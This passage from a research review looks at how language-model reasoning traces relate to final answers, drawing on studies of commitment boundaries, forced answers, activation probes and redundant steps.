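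In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning trace and recorded its confidence. They left out questions that it could answer correctly without a trace. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence mostly rose in one jump, typically 4.6 times as large as the next-largest rise. They call the sentence where this jump happens the commitment boundary. The boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Google's gemma-4-26B, but after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

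Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty, while Goodfire emphasizes difficulty. These findings are easy to reconcile because Goodfire's contrast depends largely on the kind of recall questions that Scalena and colleagues removed.

They also found that tokens before the boundary matter. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they changed a share of the numbers by up to 5 and made the model answer again. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after it. With half of them changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the content of a trace doesn't matter, although a stricter test would check whether the new answers followed from the altered numbers.

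The comparison is somewhat biased against the later tokens. When the researchers changed the early numbers, they also cut off everything after the boundary, so the model could not use later tokens to correct the errors. When they changed half the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so that part of the trace does affect some answers.

The early part of a trace often contained a real search. On MATH-500, some gpt-oss-20b traces went through one or more confident but temporary answers before the final one. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. In the Apple puzzle study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, models often found the solution to a simple puzzle early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, they explored wrong solutions first and found the right one late. On the hardest puzzles, they never found it.

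### Decisions before the first token

Some decisions seem to come before the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from activations whether a model would call a tool, sometimes before it had written anything. Altering the activations to push the model toward the opposite choice changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace. For decisions like these, the text is partly a rationalization of a choice the model would have made anyway.

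*Why2Speak* (2026) found the reverse in a model that can act or abstain. The paper scored how well a probe could predict the decision, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, the score was still between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as for a prediction from the text alone, and it reached 0.976 only at the end.

Probes can also mislead, because one that seems to find a settled answer may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and read its activations just before it first named a wrong one. A probe identified that wrong candidate 96.6% of the time, but a second probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. However, when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with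 reasoning switched on, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, which supports Goodfire's result on similar questions.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that activations from the first few tokens indicate whether the final answer will be correct, even among problems of similar difficulty. Predicting whether an answer will be correct is different from reading the answer itself. The finding fits the explanation that long failed traces have often gone wrong near the start.

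Forced answers avoid the problem with probes because the model has to answer. But a check that confirms a right answer leaves it unchanged, so the check is counted as redundant even if the model had a good reason to be unsure. Goodfire found that R1 backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often per step when the probe was confident throughout, so backtracking and reconsidering do reflect uncertainty to some extent. They didn't consistently coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, though, and Scalena and colleagues found plenty of hedging after the commitment boundary.

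Redundant steps also occur before the end. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored each step in eleven models' traces by how much it affected the final answer, and found steps with almost no effect mixed in with the important ones. More than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems had almost no effect. A single step's score can be too low when another step supplies the same result, because the model can do without either one but not both. Removing many steps together is a better test of redundancy, and removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy.

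### Predictions and evidence

The table puts the four explanations alongside the earlier ones.

| Explanation | If tokens are removed or replaced | If tokens are added, or problems are unfamiliar | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serial computation | losing a needed step spoils the answer | added tokens help until the steps are done; unfamiliar problems still need their steps | swapped traces fail in long arithmetic | swapped traces work in small maze models |
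| written search and checking | changing a plan or a correction changes the outcome | added tokens allow more attempts; the method may carry over | resampled sentences; Llama's gains on Countdown | much checking changes nothing |
| prompt augmentation, strong version | other text works if it follows a learned pattern | added tokens help only if they fit the pattern; unfamiliar problems may not fit | swapped traces in small maze models | altered numbers change answers |
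| compiled verifier feedback | removal costs little on familiar problems | added tokens do little on unfamiliar problems | recall answers available at the start | AIME answers that need thousands of tokens |
| writing after settling | removing the end changes little | added tokens change little, even on some hard problems | forced answers after each sentence | late corrections, as in the 19-bit example |
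| distance from training data | no clear prediction | traces lengthen on unfamiliar problems | runaway traces on open grids | steady growth with the number of variables |
| training bias | removing the excess costs little | length depends on the update formula | shorter wrong answers under Dr. GRPO | growth alongside reward after the correction |
| a sign of trouble | restarting works better than keeping a bad start | added tokens rescue few wrong traces | lower accuracy after the first fifth of a failed trace | some wrong answers recover |

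The evidence against an explanation usually limits its range. Recall questions, for instance, can fit compiled feedback well even though AIME problems don't.

### Several explanations in one trace

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different things. A biased formula can explain why a model writes so much, verifier feedback can explain where its methods came from, and serial computation can explain why some of the tokens are necessary. The explanations conflict when they make different claims about the same tokens in the same trace. For example, an intermediate result is not just a meaningless prompt if changing it changes the answer in the way arithmetic requires.

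The trace about binary digits combines several of them. The conversion to decimal is serial computation, the move from 20 to 19 is self-correcting search, and the model presumably learned the methods in training. If the model had then confirmed 19 five more times, the trace would also have contained text written after the answer was settled.

This mixture leaves the two camps less to disagree about than their language suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens need not have an interpretable meaning, not that they never can. Goodfire, which argues that models genuinely reason on hard questions, also finds traces that continue long after the model has reached its answer.

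Writing after settling on an answer also makes trace length a poor way to compare how much work models do. Suppose two models each need 1,000 tokens to settle on an answer to the same problem. If the first settles a fifth of the way through its trace and the second three-fifths of the way through, their traces are 5,000 and about 1,670 tokens long, even though both did the same amount of work.
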